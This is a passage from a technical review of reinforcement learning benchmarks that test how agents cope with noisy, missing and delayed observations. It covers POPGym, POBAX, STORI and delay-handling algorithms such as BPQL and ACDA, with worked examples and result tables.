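Gu and colleagues also tested four algorithms designed for robustness (OMPO, RSC, ATLA and DBC), but only with changes to the environment. OMPO controlled a four-legged robot in varying wind and gravity, and a hopping robot whose body changed shape. Its return fell significantly in both cases. The other three opened doors and lifted objects whose positions or colours varied, and RSC held up better than ATLA and DBC.

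None of the four robust algorithms was tested with noisy observations, even though the paper that introduced ATLA is about robustness to adversarial changes in what the agent observes. PPO and SAC were also not run on the tests used for the robust algorithms. The benchmark's experiments therefore can't show whether robust methods beat standard ones when the observations are wrong.

Glossop and colleagues did make that comparison on the cart and pole, testing PPO and SAC alongside RARL and RAP, two methods that train the agent against adversaries. With random noise in the readings, the four did about equally well, though PPO was best at high noise levels. A sudden, lasting offset did much more damage, and PPO again did best overall. A two-step false reading hardly affected any of the agents, while errors that rose and fell in waves quickly brought the performance of all four down to nearly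 zero.

So the robust methods had no clear advantage, at least on this small task. One possible reason is that RARL and RAP train against an adversary that applies physical forces, which may not help much when the sensor readings are wrong.

### Average case and worst case

All the scores so far, apart from those for fixed shapes of error such as the offset, are averages over random errors. Average-case robustness is the expected return when the errors come from a stated distribution. For worst-case robustness, the tester sets a limit ε on how far a reading may be from the truth, and looks for the errors within that limit that lower the return most:

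worst-case return of policy π = minimum of E[return of π when it sees ν(s)], over all ν with |ν(s) − s| ≤ ε

Here ν is a rule for falsifying the observation. The error is limited in size, but the adversary sees the true state at each step and can choose the error's direction.

The two measures can rank agents differently. Suppose the boat's reading is wrong by at most 2 metres. If the error is uniformly random within that range, its variance is 4/3. The policy that corrects by the full reading then has an average cost of 1 + 4/3 = 2.33 per step. For the policy that corrects by half the reading, the long-run average cost V satisfies V = V/4 + 1/3 + 1, which gives V = 1.78, so this policy is better on average.

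The trusting policy has the lower worst-case cost when an adversary chooses the error v_t. Under this policy, x_(t+1) = w_t − v_t. The adversary can't foresee the wave w_t, so the most it can do is make every error as large as allowed, which gives a cost of 1 + 4 = 5. Under the half-correcting policy, a constant error of 2 already gives a cost of 5.33, as in the first section, and an adversary that watches the boat can raise the cost a little further.

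When a neural network controls a robot, a tester cannot check every possible rule for falsifying the readings and has to try particular attacks. The return measured under each attack is only an upper limit on the worst-case return, since a stronger attack may exist.

Gu and colleagues feature a language model as the adversary. Their program sends it the current state values, the present and previous rewards, and a permitted range for the noise. The program asks for slightly altered values if the reward has risen, and gives the reply to the agent as its observation. The request contains no information about the agent's policy, so the language model has little basis for choosing the most harmful change.

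Robust-Gymnasium tested this on PPO with Ant-v4 over 400,000 training steps, with the language model altering the readings every 100 steps. The return dropped further than it did with uniform random noise over the same range, 0.2 to 0.8, and dropped less when the language model intervened only every 500 steps. Uniform numbers in that range average 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.17, so the "random noise" was mostly bias. The language model may also have chosen larger errors on average, in which case some of its greater effect came from the size of the errors rather than how well it targeted them. Because the errors were present during training, the curves show how well PPO learned under attack, not how well a trained agent withstands one.

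### STORI: several kinds of randomness in Atari games

Robust-Gymnasium sorts disturbances by where they enter the loop between agent and simulator. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, sort them by where the uncertainty comes from, and build each kind into four Atari video games. Their types are:

- actions that the game sometimes replaces with random ones;
- random events that don't depend on the agent's action;
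- rules or observations that change partway through an episode or in cycles;
- screen images from which the agent has to work out the state, as in the ordinary games;
- missing information, such as an invisible ball or a hidden part of the screen.

The first two are mostly process noise in the terms used for the boat. The last is the closest to a faulty sensor, but it hides things rather than adding random error or delay. One of the random events is hard to classify. In Boxing, the game swaps the two fighters' colours six or seven times per episode, which arguably changes what the agent sees more than what happens in the ring.

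Barsainyan and colleagues tested two agents, DreamerV3 and STORM. Both learn a world model, a network that predicts what the game will do next, and both use information from earlier frames. Each agent trained for 100,000 steps on each version with three seeds, and then played 100 test episodes. The mean returns below exclude the versions with changing rules and some of the versions that hide information. The "random actions" version replaces 30% of the agent's actions with random ones.

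| Game | Agent | Ordinary game | Random actions | Random events | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | DreamerV3 | 60.7 | 8.7 | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| Breakout | STORM | 24.2 | 9.2 | 16.4 | 12.1 |
| Boxing | DreamerV3 | 84.2 | 39.3 | 43.0 | 56.5 |
| Boxing | STORM | 86.2 | 29.5 | 54.7 | 52.7 |
| Gopher | DreamerV3 | 3,235 | 1,137 | 11,334 | 1,521 |
| Gopher | STORM | 3,812 | 1,304 | 951 | 936 |
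| BankHeist | DreamerV3 | 562 | 198 | 664 | 850 |
| BankHeist | STORM | 1,016 | 128 | 468 | 43 |

Algorithms that did well with one kind of randomness did not reliably do well with another. In BankHeist, STORM kept 46% of its ordinary return with random events but only 4% with missing information. It scored higher than DreamerV3 in the ordinary game and lower in every altered version. However, each agent trained on the version it then played, so this is evidence about algorithms. Barsainyan and colleagues did not test agents trained with one kind of randomness on another, so the robot-hand experiment with a constant offset is a more direct test of whether robustness carries over.

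Some of the high scores have little to do with robustness. DreamerV3 scored 11,334 in Gopher, with a standard deviation of 14,761, and Barsainyan and colleagues attribute this to a quirk in how the altered game cancels rewards. In BankHeist, where the player drives a getaway car, DreamerV3 stayed near the city gates and robbed the nearest banks, so it mostly avoided the altered parts of the game. Agents can also improve their own view. When the right half of the Boxing screen was dark 75% of the time, the agents kept their opponent in the half they could see.

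A disturbance that starts late can lower scores more than one present from the start. In one version of Boxing, the opponent is invisible 70% of the time from the start, and in another this begins only after 300 steps. Although the opponent is hidden less overall in the second version, DreamerV3 scored 42.2 on it, compared with 56.5 on the first, and STORM scored 22.4, compared with 52.7. Scores varied widely between seeds, but a possible explanation for the lower scores is that the agent has to learn two ways of playing in the same amount of training.

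Barsainyan and colleagues also examined the world models themselves. In BankHeist they repeated one action for 1,000 steps, with and without a random event that moves the car to another city. The event raised the variance of the game's states by about 300, but raised the variance of the models' predictions by about 0.01 or less. They say the models underestimate the variance "by 300×", but 300 is the difference between two variances, not a ratio. The event has a probability of 0.001 per step, so it happens once on average in a run of 1,000 steps, which is very little data for judging either model.

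## POPGym and POBAX: whether a noisy task tests memory

When Gu and colleagues added noise to HalfCheetah's readings, PPO, whose policy had no memory, lost at least 84% of its return. An agent that combined several readings might have lost less, but not necessarily, because the boat's best response to noise uses only the latest reading. Researchers who want to compare agents' memories therefore need to check first that memory improves performance on the task.

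Most agents with memory use either a recurrent network, like those Duan and colleagues trained, or a transformer, which learns how much weight to give each reading in a window of past readings. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) describes the standard interpretation that the information a recurrent network carries from step to step approximates the belief.

### POPGym

*POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023) provides 15 partially observable tasks, each with three difficulty levels, and 13 types of network to try on them. Most earlier memory benchmarks involved navigating 3D scenes, which is slow to simulate and covers only one kind of hidden information. POPGym adds card games, board games, tests of recalling earlier values, and tasks that require balancing a pole or swinging it upright.

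Eleven of the 13 networks have some form of memory. The other two are a plain network that receives only the latest reading, and the same network with a step counter. Morad and colleagues trained each network with PPO three times on every version of every task, usually for 15 million steps, for a total of more than 1,700 runs. An episode's total reward, or return, lies between −1 and 1, and a run's score is its mean return during the best stretch of training.

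The GRU, a fairly simple recurrent network, had the best average score, 0.349, compared with 0.067 for the plain network. But memory did not help on every task. The plain network scored highest on almost all the maze tasks, probably because an agent can explore most mazes by following a wall. On the easy version of Battleship, the two scored nearly the same, −0.325 for the plain network and −0.320 for the GRU. The network with the step counter nearly solved the easy version of a pole-balancing task with hidden positions, although the step number doesn't reveal where the pole is.

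Two of the tasks, noisy CartPole and noisy Pendulum, add Gaussian noise to the readings. Tao and colleagues, who later built the benchmark POBAX, cite both as tasks on which memoryless agents already perform well, but POPGym's published scores contradict this. On noisy CartPole, the plain network scored 0.515 at the easy level and 0.302 at the medium level, while the GRU scored 0.995 and 0.642.

However, the noisy tasks also hide all positions and show only speeds, so the need for memory may not come from the noise. POPGym includes the same tasks without noise, which makes it possible to check. The scores for Pendulum, in which the agent swings up a pole, were:

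| Version | Latest reading only | Last four readings | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, no noise | 0.448 | 0.906 | 0.913 |
| Easy, noise | 0.387 | 0.832 | 0.894 |
| Hard, no noise | 0.477 | 0.824 | 0.828 |
| Hard, noise | 0.351 | 0.561 | 0.657 |

The GRU's lead over the plain network is about as large without noise as with it (0.47 without and 0.51 with at the easy level, 0.35 and 0.31 at the hard level). So memory helps mostly because the positions are hidden.

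Noise did change how much memory the agent needed. Without noise, an agent that saw the last four readings did as well as the GRU, but with noise it fell behind by 0.06 and 0.10. Gravity changes the pole's speed at a rate that depends on its angle, so a few exact speeds reveal a lot about the angle. Noise can hide these small changes, and then the agent has to combine more readings. Each score comes from only three runs, but the standard deviations in the last two columns are all below 0.02.

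### Memory improvability

The POBAX benchmark is designed around a property that Tao and colleagues call memory improvability. A task is memory improvable if an agent that receives more information about the state clearly outscores one that receives less, all else being roughly equal. If the extra information doesn't raise the score, an agent that recovers it by remembering shouldn't score higher either.

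Their main example is Battleship, in which the agent fires at squares on a grid to sink hidden ships. They describe three levels of observation:

- **Latest result:** the agent learns only whether its last shot hit.
- **Perfect memory:** the agent sees a grid with all its past hits and misses.
- **Full state:** the agent also sees where the ships are.

POBAX's version has a 10 × 10 grid and four ships that cover 14 squares. The agent loses 1 point per shot and gains 100 once it has sunk all four ships. An agent that sees the ships can finish in 14 shots and score 86. The software forbids firing at the same square twice, so an agent that fires at random needs about 94 shots on average and scores about 6. Even an agent with perfect memory could not reliably score 86, because it has to miss sometimes to find the ships, so the fair target for an agent with memory is the score with perfect memory.

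The choice of target can also decide whether a task counts as memory improvable. For the boat with noisy readings, seeing the true position halves the best possible cost, but remembering past readings doesn't reduce it. Comparing with the full state would therefore wrongly label the task memory improvable, while comparing with perfect memory would not. A later section covers targets that use only the information available to the learner.

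### What POBAX includes

Tao and colleagues divide partial observability into eight categories, which can overlap:

- noise added to the readings;
- objects that block the view;
- objects whose condition or position the agent has to keep track of;
- uncertainty about where the agent is;
- missing positions or speeds;
- opponents with unknown policies;
- surroundings that change between episodes;
- long random sequences that the agent has to memorise.

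POBAX describes its list of categories of partial observability as incomplete, and the list has no category for bias or delay. The benchmark leaves out tasks with opponents, which other benchmarks cover, and tasks with random sequences, which test only the length of memory. It also has no tasks in the added-noise category.

The 11 tasks each have a reference agent with more information:

| Task | What the agent sees | What the reference agent sees | Training steps |
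|---|---|---|---|
| T-Maze | A direction, at the start only | The direction at every step | 1 million |
| RockSample, two sizes | The result of the latest check of a rock | The latest result for every rock | 5 million |
| Battleship | The last shot and whether it hit | All hits and misses | 10 million |
| Walker and HalfCheetah | Speeds | Speeds and positions | 50 million |
| Two mazes | The six squares in front of it | The whole maze | 10 and 100 million |
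| Ant and HalfCheetah from images | One small image | The robot's readings as numbers | 5 million |
| Crafter without inventory | An image that hides the agent's possessions | The possessions as well | 500 million |

T-Maze is the simplest task. The agent is told at the start whether to turn up or down at the end of a corridor, and gets 4 points for the correct turn and −0.1 for the wrong one. An agent without memory can only guess, which earns 1.95 points on average before discounting.

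Some reference agents differ from the ordinary memoryless agents in more than the information they receive. For RockSample and for the Walker and HalfCheetah tasks in the table's fourth row, Tao and colleagues gave the reference agent a recurrent network because it worked better than a plain one. The reference for Crafter is a transformer. The Battleship reference is an untrained program that works out where the ships are likely to be. In the two image tasks, the reference agent doesn't have to interpret an image, so some of its lead may be unrelated to memory.

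### Network type, network width and parallel simulators

Network type can change the score more than the hidden information does. Tao and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, hiding either the speeds or the positions. They compared three agents over 30 seeds: a memoryless agent with partial readings, a memoryless agent with the full state, and a recurrent agent with partial readings. On most of these tasks, including Ant and Walker with only positions visible, the recurrent agent beat the memoryless agent with the full state.

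An agent can't gain an advantage by seeing less, so the recurrent network must have helped in some other way, perhaps because it was easier to train or better suited to controlling a body. Tao and colleagues also gave the memory agents their previous action as an extra input, which their description of the memoryless agent doesn't mention. That input can help by itself, as it did for the boat with a delayed reading.

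HalfCheetah and Walker with only speeds visible were exceptions, and Tao and colleagues kept these two for POBAX. On both, a memoryless agent with the full state beat one with partial readings. Since both agents had the same type of network, this is good evidence that the missing positions matter in these tasks.

Network width, the number of units in each layer, also affected the results. On Walker with only speeds visible, scores rose as the width increased from 32 to 64 to 256, though by less each time. Comparing a wide recurrent network with a narrow plain one would therefore overstate the value of memory.

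The number of simulators run in parallel also affected performance. PPO collects experience from several copies of a task at once before each network update. In one maze, agents generally did better with 256 copies than with 64 for the same total number of training steps. Using more copies means fewer updates, each based on more data. The experiments on width and on parallel copies each used five seeds.

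Tao and colleagues recommend fixing such settings for each task and using them for every algorithm, while tuning settings such as the learning rate separately. They think untuned settings may explain why memory appeared useless in POPGym's Battleship. Morad and colleagues had chosen their settings by trial and error on two simple recall tasks and used them on all 15. In POBAX's Battleship, the memory methods beat the memoryless agent. The settings may not be the whole explanation, because the two versions have different rewards and different rules about repeated shots. Still, POPGym's result doesn't show that Battleship is a poor test of memory.

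### Three methods with memory

For the main comparison, Tao and colleagues trained three kinds of memory agent, all based on PPO. One used a GRU, and another used Transformer-XL, which stores information from earlier windows so that it can use a longer history. The third used a GRU with an extra training signal called the λ-discrepancy, the difference between two estimates of future reward that look ahead over different lengths of time. The estimates should agree if the agent's memory has captured everything relevant about the state, so training penalises the difference.

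The team tried various settings with 3 to 10 seeds per task, chose the best for each method, and ran those with 30 seeds. All three methods scored higher than the memoryless agent and lower than the reference agent. The paper reports these scores as curves with 95% confidence intervals and doesn't rank the methods. Tao and colleagues left a third maze out of the benchmark because it was too difficult for all three methods. They attribute the difficulty partly to how rarely an agent finds the goal while exploring.

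The results are good evidence that agents with memory do better on these tasks and that there is still room for improvement. They are weaker evidence about how much of the gain comes from remembering, because the memoryless agent always used a plain network, and the robot experiment had already shown that a recurrent network can help for other reasons. Ruling this out on each task would also require scores for the same memory network given the full state.

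Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, provide that comparison. Their ten games come in pairs, one fully and one partially observable, with the same rules, actions and image size. Write J for the average return. They define two quantities:

Observability Gap = J(memory network, full state) − J(memory network, partial observations)

Memory Bias = J(memory network, full state) − J(plain network, full state)

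Memory Bias has nothing to do with biased readings. It is the effect of adding a memory network to a task that doesn't need one, and it can be positive or negative. Subtracting the gap from the bias gives

Memory Bias − Observability Gap = J(memory network, partial observations) − J(plain network, full state)

The right-hand side is the comparison Tao and colleagues made on the masked robots. It was positive on most of the robots, so the recurrent network's other advantages outweighed the loss from the hidden information.

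In experiments with five seeds, Memory Bias differed between seven kinds of memory network, so a higher return on a partially observable game doesn't prove that a network remembers better. Wang, He and colleagues also varied the size of the memory network on two of the games. Larger networks tended to have a smaller Observability Gap but a worse Memory Bias, so they made up for more of the missing information but were harder to train.

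Memory can also do harm when a reading is wrong. In the fully observable games, the latest image contains all the agent needs, but the networks' estimates of future reward still depended on images from throughout the episode. Wang, He and colleagues showed that an unfamiliar observation could therefore affect an agent's actions long afterwards. This could matter when a sensor fails temporarily, since a bad reading stops affecting a memoryless agent as soon as the sensor recovers.

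The Observability Gap measures a failure of memory only if the observations are enough to work out the state, which is the case Wang, He and colleagues set out to study. With noise, they usually aren't enough. One of their games, NoisyPole, adds random disturbances, so even an agent with perfect memory might have a gap there.

*Remember what you did?* (2026) controls for similar differences in robot manipulation. Its four simulated pushing tasks use the same physics and differ only in the kind of information they hide. The agents with and without memory use the same component to generate actions.

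### When noise calls for memory

Tao and colleagues suggest that added noise may not be the best way to measure progress on partial observability. Their POPGym example doesn't support this, but the boat example does, and it also shows that weak process noise isn't enough to make memory useful. If the variance of the waves is reduced from 1 to 0.01, the boat's position changes very little compared with the sensor's error variance of 2. The best policy then corrects only about 7% of each reading, for an average cost of about 0.15. It still needs no memory, because the agent's past moves already reflect the earlier readings.

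Memory does help if the agent can't move what it is measuring. Suppose the agent has to report the position of a drifting buoy and is scored on the squared error of its report. The position y changes by a random amount with variance q at each step, and the reading again has an error variance of 2. An agent that reports its latest reading has an average squared error of 2, and in the long run no memoryless agent does better.

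An agent with memory can combine the new reading with its previous estimate. Let p be the variance of its belief after a reading. The buoy then drifts, which raises the variance to p + q, and the next reading reduces it again. For two independent sources of information, the inverses of the variances add, so in the long run

1/p = 1/(p + q) + 1/2

which simplifies to p² + qp = 2q. The average costs are:

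| Variance of the drift, q | Latest reading only | All readings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.14 |

Memory is nearly useless when the buoy moves quickly, because old readings are out of date, but when it moves slowly the agent can average many readings and reduce the cost by more than 90%. So noise tests memory only if the state changes slowly compared with the error and the agent's own actions haven't already taken the earlier readings into account. Most robots probably fall between the boat and the buoy, because a motor can change a joint's position but can't cancel an error in a single step.

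POBAX itself contains a task much like the slow buoy, although Tao and colleagues classify it as object uncertainty. In RockSample, a rover earns 10 points for each good rock it samples and loses 10 for each bad one. It can check a rock from a distance d, and the sensor is right with probability

½ × (1 + 2^(−d/d_max))

where d_max is the greatest possible distance. The sensor is always right at a distance of zero, and right 75% of the time at the greatest distance. Checking a rock doesn't change it, so repeated checks are worth combining. At 75% accuracy, the majority result of three independent checks is right about 84% of the time.

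This also reveals a flaw in the reference for RockSample. Tao and colleagues call its observation "perfect memory", but it keeps only the latest result for each rock, so an agent that counts all the results has better information. The reference agent has a recurrent network and could learn to count too, but its score isn't necessarily the highest that an agent with memory could reach.

A noisy task can therefore be a good test of memory, but a tester has to show this for each task. One way is to compare the best memoryless policy with the best policy that uses all the readings, as in the buoy example. When a task is too complicated to solve exactly, comparing several lengths of memory gives some indication, as in POPGym's Pendulum.

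### Tasks with a set memory demand

Even when noise requires an agent to use memory, it also destroys information, so a lower score could have either cause. In *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) build tasks in which they can change the demand on memory separately. They define this demand as the set of past steps an agent needs to predict the next observation and reward as well as it could from the whole history.

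In their simplest task, each observation is a number between 0 and 1. The next observation is the fractional part of the sum of the last k. If k is 2 and the last two numbers were 0.7 and 0.6, the next is 0.3. The agent earns a point for saying which of eight equal intervals the next number will fall in. An agent that knows only the 0.6 has at best a one in eight chance of being right, because the missing number could be anything. The same is true for larger k if the agent knows only the last k − 1 numbers.

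Wang, Li and colleagues trained agents for a million steps with ten seeds. Scores fell as k rose, with both PPO and DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action. A simple recurrent network did about as well as the more elaborate LSTM when the rule added the numbers, but the LSTM was clearly better when the rule added their squares.

Another method starts with an ordinary MDP and mixes each state with the one before it:

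o_t = s_t + w s_(t−1)

The first observation is just the first state. An agent that remembers it can subtract w times that state from the second observation to get the second state, and so on. No information is lost, so the best possible return is the same as in the original task. Written in terms of the observations alone, the present state is

s_t = o_t − w o_(t−1) + w² o_(t−2) − …

The size of w determines how far back the agent has to look. With w = 0.5, the observation from ten steps ago has a weight of only 0.001, but with w = 0.9375 its weight is 0.52. Wang, Li and colleagues raised w in steps from 0.5 to 1, and also tried the negative values. On a task in which the agent has to name the interval containing the current state, scores fell at every step. On CartPole the fall was smaller, and scores jumped at the last step with w = −1, when the agent sees the change in the state. They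 suggest that CartPole's state contains redundant information, which may make the change easier to learn from. So even with the best possible return held constant, how hard a task is to learn depends on more than the amount of memory it needs.

Mixing the states lets a tester measure memory without the information loss that noise causes. But because mixing adds no random errors to average out, an agent that does well may still be poor at combining noisy readings.

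Wang, Li and colleagues also delayed the rewards but left the observations intact. As in the Real-World RL Suite, this doesn't change the best policy, which needs only the current state. Agents with memory did no better than the plain network. Delayed reward is a useful control because if a memory network did better on such a task, its advantage would have to come from something other than remembering past states, such as its size or how easily it trains.

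## Delayed MuJoCo tasks: why deterministic simulators hide the cost of delay

When Wang, Li and colleagues mixed each state with the one before it, they made tasks harder to learn without lowering the best possible return. A delay does the same in many simulators. MuJoCo, the physics engine behind HalfCheetah, Ant and the DeepMind Control Suite, is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. An agent that sees an old state and remembers its actions since then has enough information to calculate the present state, as the boat's agent could on calm water. The many tests of delay that use MuJoCo tasks can show how hard that calculation is to learn, but not how much a delay lowers the best possible return on a machine whose future is partly random.

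### Constant, random and unobservable delays

A constant delay always lasts the same number of steps, while a random delay varies. A delay is observable if the agent knows its length when it chooses an action, for example because each observation carries a time stamp. Wikman and colleagues point out that the delay before an action takes effect is unobservable, because its causes can arise after the agent has sent the action.

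The standard remedy for a constant observation delay of d steps is the augmented state from the first section, the last observed state plus the actions since then:

x_t = (s_(t−d), a_(t−d), …, a_(t−1))

The last observed state and the actions taken since then contain everything the agent can know about the present. If the delay is random but observable, the agent can still use this information, but the number of actions varies. Observations may then arrive out of order. If each one shows the full state, the agent can ignore all but the one recorded most recently. If each shows only part of the state, as a camera image does, an older observation that arrives late can still add information.

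An agent can have the information it needs to compensate for a delay and still not learn to use it. Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018), in *At Human Speed*, trained agents on six Atari games with action delays of up to five steps, or a third of a second. They showed the agents the queue of actions waiting to be executed, which in principle gave the agents perfect information. Scores still fell significantly as the delay grew, except in Ms. Pacman, where the results were mixed.

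### Does only the total delay matter?

In *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) write that only the sum of the delays in observing, computing and acting matters for decisions. In *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026) prove a version of this claim for fixed delays, which also covers teams of agents with different delays.

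The proof compares what the agent knows under observation delay and under action delay. In both cases, if the total delay is d steps, the agent chooses the action that takes effect at step t from its observations up to step t − d and its own actions up to step t − 1. Every policy for one kind of delay therefore has a counterpart for the other that produces the same trajectories in the simulated task with the same probabilities. It also follows that observation and action delays add up, as they did in the Real-World RL Suite's combined tests.

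The two cases are equivalent only if they also start the same way. With late observations, the agent chooses its first d actions before it has seen anything. With late actions, the queue needs actions to run until the agent's first choice takes effect, and Sintes and colleagues require those actions to come from the same policy. A wrapper that fills the queue with zeros breaks the equivalence, because the robot's motors then do nothing for the first d steps.

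The theorem doesn't cover how easily an agent learns. A late action also separates the agent's choice from its reward, as in the Real-World RL Suite. Sintes and colleagues analyze the effect on Q-learning, which updates the estimated value of each choice using the next reward. If actions take effect k steps late, the next reward results from a choice made k steps earlier, so Q-learning credits the wrong action. Delaying each update by k steps can prevent this. Another solution is to train with late observations and then use the policy with late actions. On Multiwalker, a task in which several simulated robots have to coordinate, the team did this without retraining.

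The total delay is also not enough if the action delay is random and unobservable. Suppose the boat is on calm water, one metre off the mark, and the agent has sent an order to correct this. The boat is now on the mark if the order has arrived, and still one metre off if it hasn't. The agent can't tell which, so it doesn't know where the boat is, although nothing in the water is random. With only an observation delay it would know, because its actions take effect at once. Random action delays can therefore lower the best possible return even in a deterministic simulator, unless the robot holds every order until a fixed time.

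### Why a fixed delay can cost nothing

In a deterministic simulator, the next state is a function of the present state and action, s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t). An agent with a perfect model of f can start from the last observed state, apply f once for each action since then, and arrive at the present state exactly. It can then choose the action it would have chosen without the delay. Wikman and colleagues conclude that the best achievable value is the same with or without a fixed delay. (The first d steps of an episode are an exception if the starting state is random, since no observation has arrived yet.)

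They use a coin to show that this is no longer true when the transitions are random. At every step someone flips a fair coin, and the agent earns 1 point for naming the face showing. Without a delay, the agent sees the current flip and earns 1 point per step. With a delay of one step, it sees only the previous flip, which is independent of the current one, so it has to guess and earns half a point per step on average. Neither a memory nor a perfect model can recover the loss.

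A second step of delay would not make the coin's agent do any worse, because the first has already made its information worthless. The boat loses information gradually. With waves, its best average cost under a delay of d steps is d + 1, so every extra step adds 1. On calm water, its best long-run cost is zero at any fixed delay. The information lost to a delay therefore depends on how much process noise enters between the observed state and the moment the action takes effect, so a test without process noise can't measure this loss.

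### Adding noise to the actions

Wikman and colleagues used BPQL, an algorithm designed for constant delays, to check the effect of process noise. Like many algorithms, BPQL trains an actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which estimates the return that follows. An augmented state gets longer as the delay grows, which makes it harder to learn from, so BPQL gives it only to the actor. The critic can learn from the true state at each step, because that state has arrived by the time training takes place.

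To make MuJoCo's transitions random, the team added a Gaussian error to every action before the simulator carried it out. At a noise level of 5%, the error's standard deviation is 5% of the range of the action. For a motor that accepts commands from −1 to 1, that is 0.1. They trained BPQL for a million steps at each combination of noise and constant delay, and tested it under the same conditions. The returns were:

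| Robot | Action noise | Delay 3 | Delay 9 | Delay 15 | Delay 21 | Delay 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | None | 8,159 | 5,778 | 5,862 | 5,774 | 3,903 |
| HalfCheetah | 5% | 7,121 | 5,011 | 4,993 | 4,779 | 4,517 |
| HalfCheetah | 20% | 4,929 | 2,903 | 1,907 | 1,776 | 1,301 |
| Humanoid | None | 5,266 | 5,483 | 5,384 | 4,837 | 3,639 |
| Humanoid | 2.5% | 5,292 | 5,385 | 5,457 | 2,200 | 740 |

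Without noise, HalfCheetah's return falls by 29% as the delay increases from 3 to 9 steps, then hardly changes from 9 to 21. An agent with a perfect model would lose almost nothing at any of these delays, so the fall reflects difficulty in learning rather than lost information. With 20% noise, the return keeps falling and is 64% lower at a delay of 21 steps than at 3.

The extra loss fits the argument about information, but it doesn't measure lost information exactly, because random transitions also make the task harder to learn. On Humanoid, 2.5% noise makes almost no difference up to a delay of 15 steps, but at 18 steps the return drops sharply to 1,692. Humanoid's episodes end early if the robot falls, so slightly worse control could greatly reduce the return. Each score is also the best of 100 checks made during training, which favours lucky results.

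Other experiments also suggest that the noise-free losses come from learning. Lee and colleagues ran BPQL on an older version of HalfCheetah, apparently without added noise, and got a return of 3,063 at a constant delay of 20 steps. That is little more than half the return Wikman and colleagues got at 21 steps. The two teams scored their agents differently, but lost information can't explain the gap because the robot is deterministic in both cases.

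In *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?*, López and Cruz (2026) tested agents on DelayBench, which adds fixed delays of 0 to 16 steps to eight standard control tasks. Their score averages an agent's performance over these delays. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than random actions, and a score of 1 would mean that at every delay it matched the best single episode of any algorithm. They trained each agent with 20 random seeds.

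On Pendulum, giving SAC the actions it had already sent raised its score from 0.18 to 0.81. On HalfCheetah the score rose only from 0.03 to 0.19, and on a task of balancing a pole on a cart it stayed at 0.02, even though the agent now had enough information to calculate the present state. BPQL can use the same information better in the balancing task. Lee and colleagues report that it achieved a return of 935 at a constant delay of ten steps, compared with 964 for SAC without a delay.

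López and Cruz also improved training without giving the actor more information. Their method gives the critic the true state, much as BPQL does, while the actor receives only the old state, without its past actions. This raised the score from SAC's 0.18 to 0.63 on Pendulum and from 0.03 to 0.24 on HalfCheetah, but again made no difference on the balancing task.

### Random delays and the cost of waiting

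For their main experiments, Wikman and colleagues used random delays that the agent can't observe in advance. Each delay covers the whole round trip, from observing the state to carrying out the action. They come from three kinds of source:

- **Switching:** The delay is usually 1 step and sometimes 2, but in bad spells, which last 20 steps on average, it is 22 to 24. From the switching probabilities, the system is in a bad spell about 14% of the time. A second version alternates between 4 and 32 steps.
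- **Queueing:** The delay is the time a simulated packet spends in a queue, which fluctuates more and has no upper limit.
- **Measured WiFi:** The team recorded 100,000 round trips in a university library at lunchtime and as many in an office after hours. The median was 1 step in both places. The average was 2.8 steps in the library and 1.2 in the office, and the longest delay was 49.

The simulator replays the WiFi delays in their original order, so long delays still come in clusters. However, the recordings count delays in steps of 8 milliseconds, while a step on HalfCheetah or Ant lasts 50 milliseconds. A delay of 16 steps was about 0.13 seconds on the library's network, but it lasts 0.8 seconds for these two robots.

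BPQL and VDPO both need a constant delay. VDPO first learns a policy without delay, then trains the delayed agent to imitate it. To include both methods in the comparison, Wikman and colleagues held every action until an assumed worst-case delay had passed. They set this delay to 24 steps for the first switching process and 16 for the queue. For the library WiFi they also used 16 steps, which covers 99% of the recorded delays.

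Lee and colleagues' "conservative agent" applies the same idea to observations. It holds each early observation until the maximum delay has passed. With this addition, BPQL did about as well under random delays as under a constant delay of the maximum length. Averaged over six MuJoCo tasks, it kept 91% of delay-free SAC's advantage over random actions when the maximum delay was 5 steps, 81% at 10 and 48% at 20. The best competing method at each maximum delay kept 63%, 47% and 37%.

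But waiting means ignoring newer information, which can hurt performance. Suppose the boat's observations are delayed by the first switching process, and the agent knows how old each one is. With waves, its best average cost is 25 if it always waits 24 steps, and about 4 if it uses the newest observation available. On calm water, both agents can hold the boat exactly on the mark once the first observation has arrived, so the test would show no difference between them.

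Lee and colleagues don't mention adding noise to their tasks. Their results are good evidence that waiting makes it easier to learn with random delays, but can't show what the agent loses by waiting. Lee and colleagues expect problems when very long delays are possible but rare. They suggest setting a limit below the longest possible delay and reusing the last state whenever an observation arrives later than that.

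### Planning for several possible delays

In ACDA, the algorithm Wikman and colleagues propose, the agent avoids waiting for the worst-case delay by sending the robot a table of actions instead of a single action. The robot uses the first row if the table arrives after one step, the second if it arrives after two, and so on. If the next table is late, the robot continues with the later entries in the same row. A small program on the robot picks the row when the table arrives and later reports the actual delay to the agent.

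To fill the row for a delay of k steps, the agent must know which of its earlier actions the robot will have carried out by then. ACDA assumes its earlier tables also took k steps to arrive, which is a good guess if delays change slowly. A learned model then predicts the distribution of states in which the new action will take effect, and the actor chooses an action for that distribution.

With 5% action noise, ACDA had the highest return in 24 of 25 combinations of robot and delay process. On HalfCheetah with the library's WiFi delays, it scored 8,369, compared with 4,159 for VDPO and 3,209 for BPQL. Plain SAC, which ignores the delay, scored 3,325, slightly more than BPQL. BPQL always waited 16 steps, although the delay was usually one.

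The size of ACDA's lead depends partly on the delay that the constant-delay methods assume. Wikman and colleagues also ran those methods with shorter assumed delays, which the true delay sometimes exceeded. This helped on some tasks and hurt on others. ACDA still came first in 15 of the 25 combinations when compared with the best result from any assumed delay. The team also tested ACDA's learned model in a constant-delay agent, and concluded that the gains come from adapting to the delay, not from the model itself.

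The noise level also affects the ranking. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the returns under the first switching process were:

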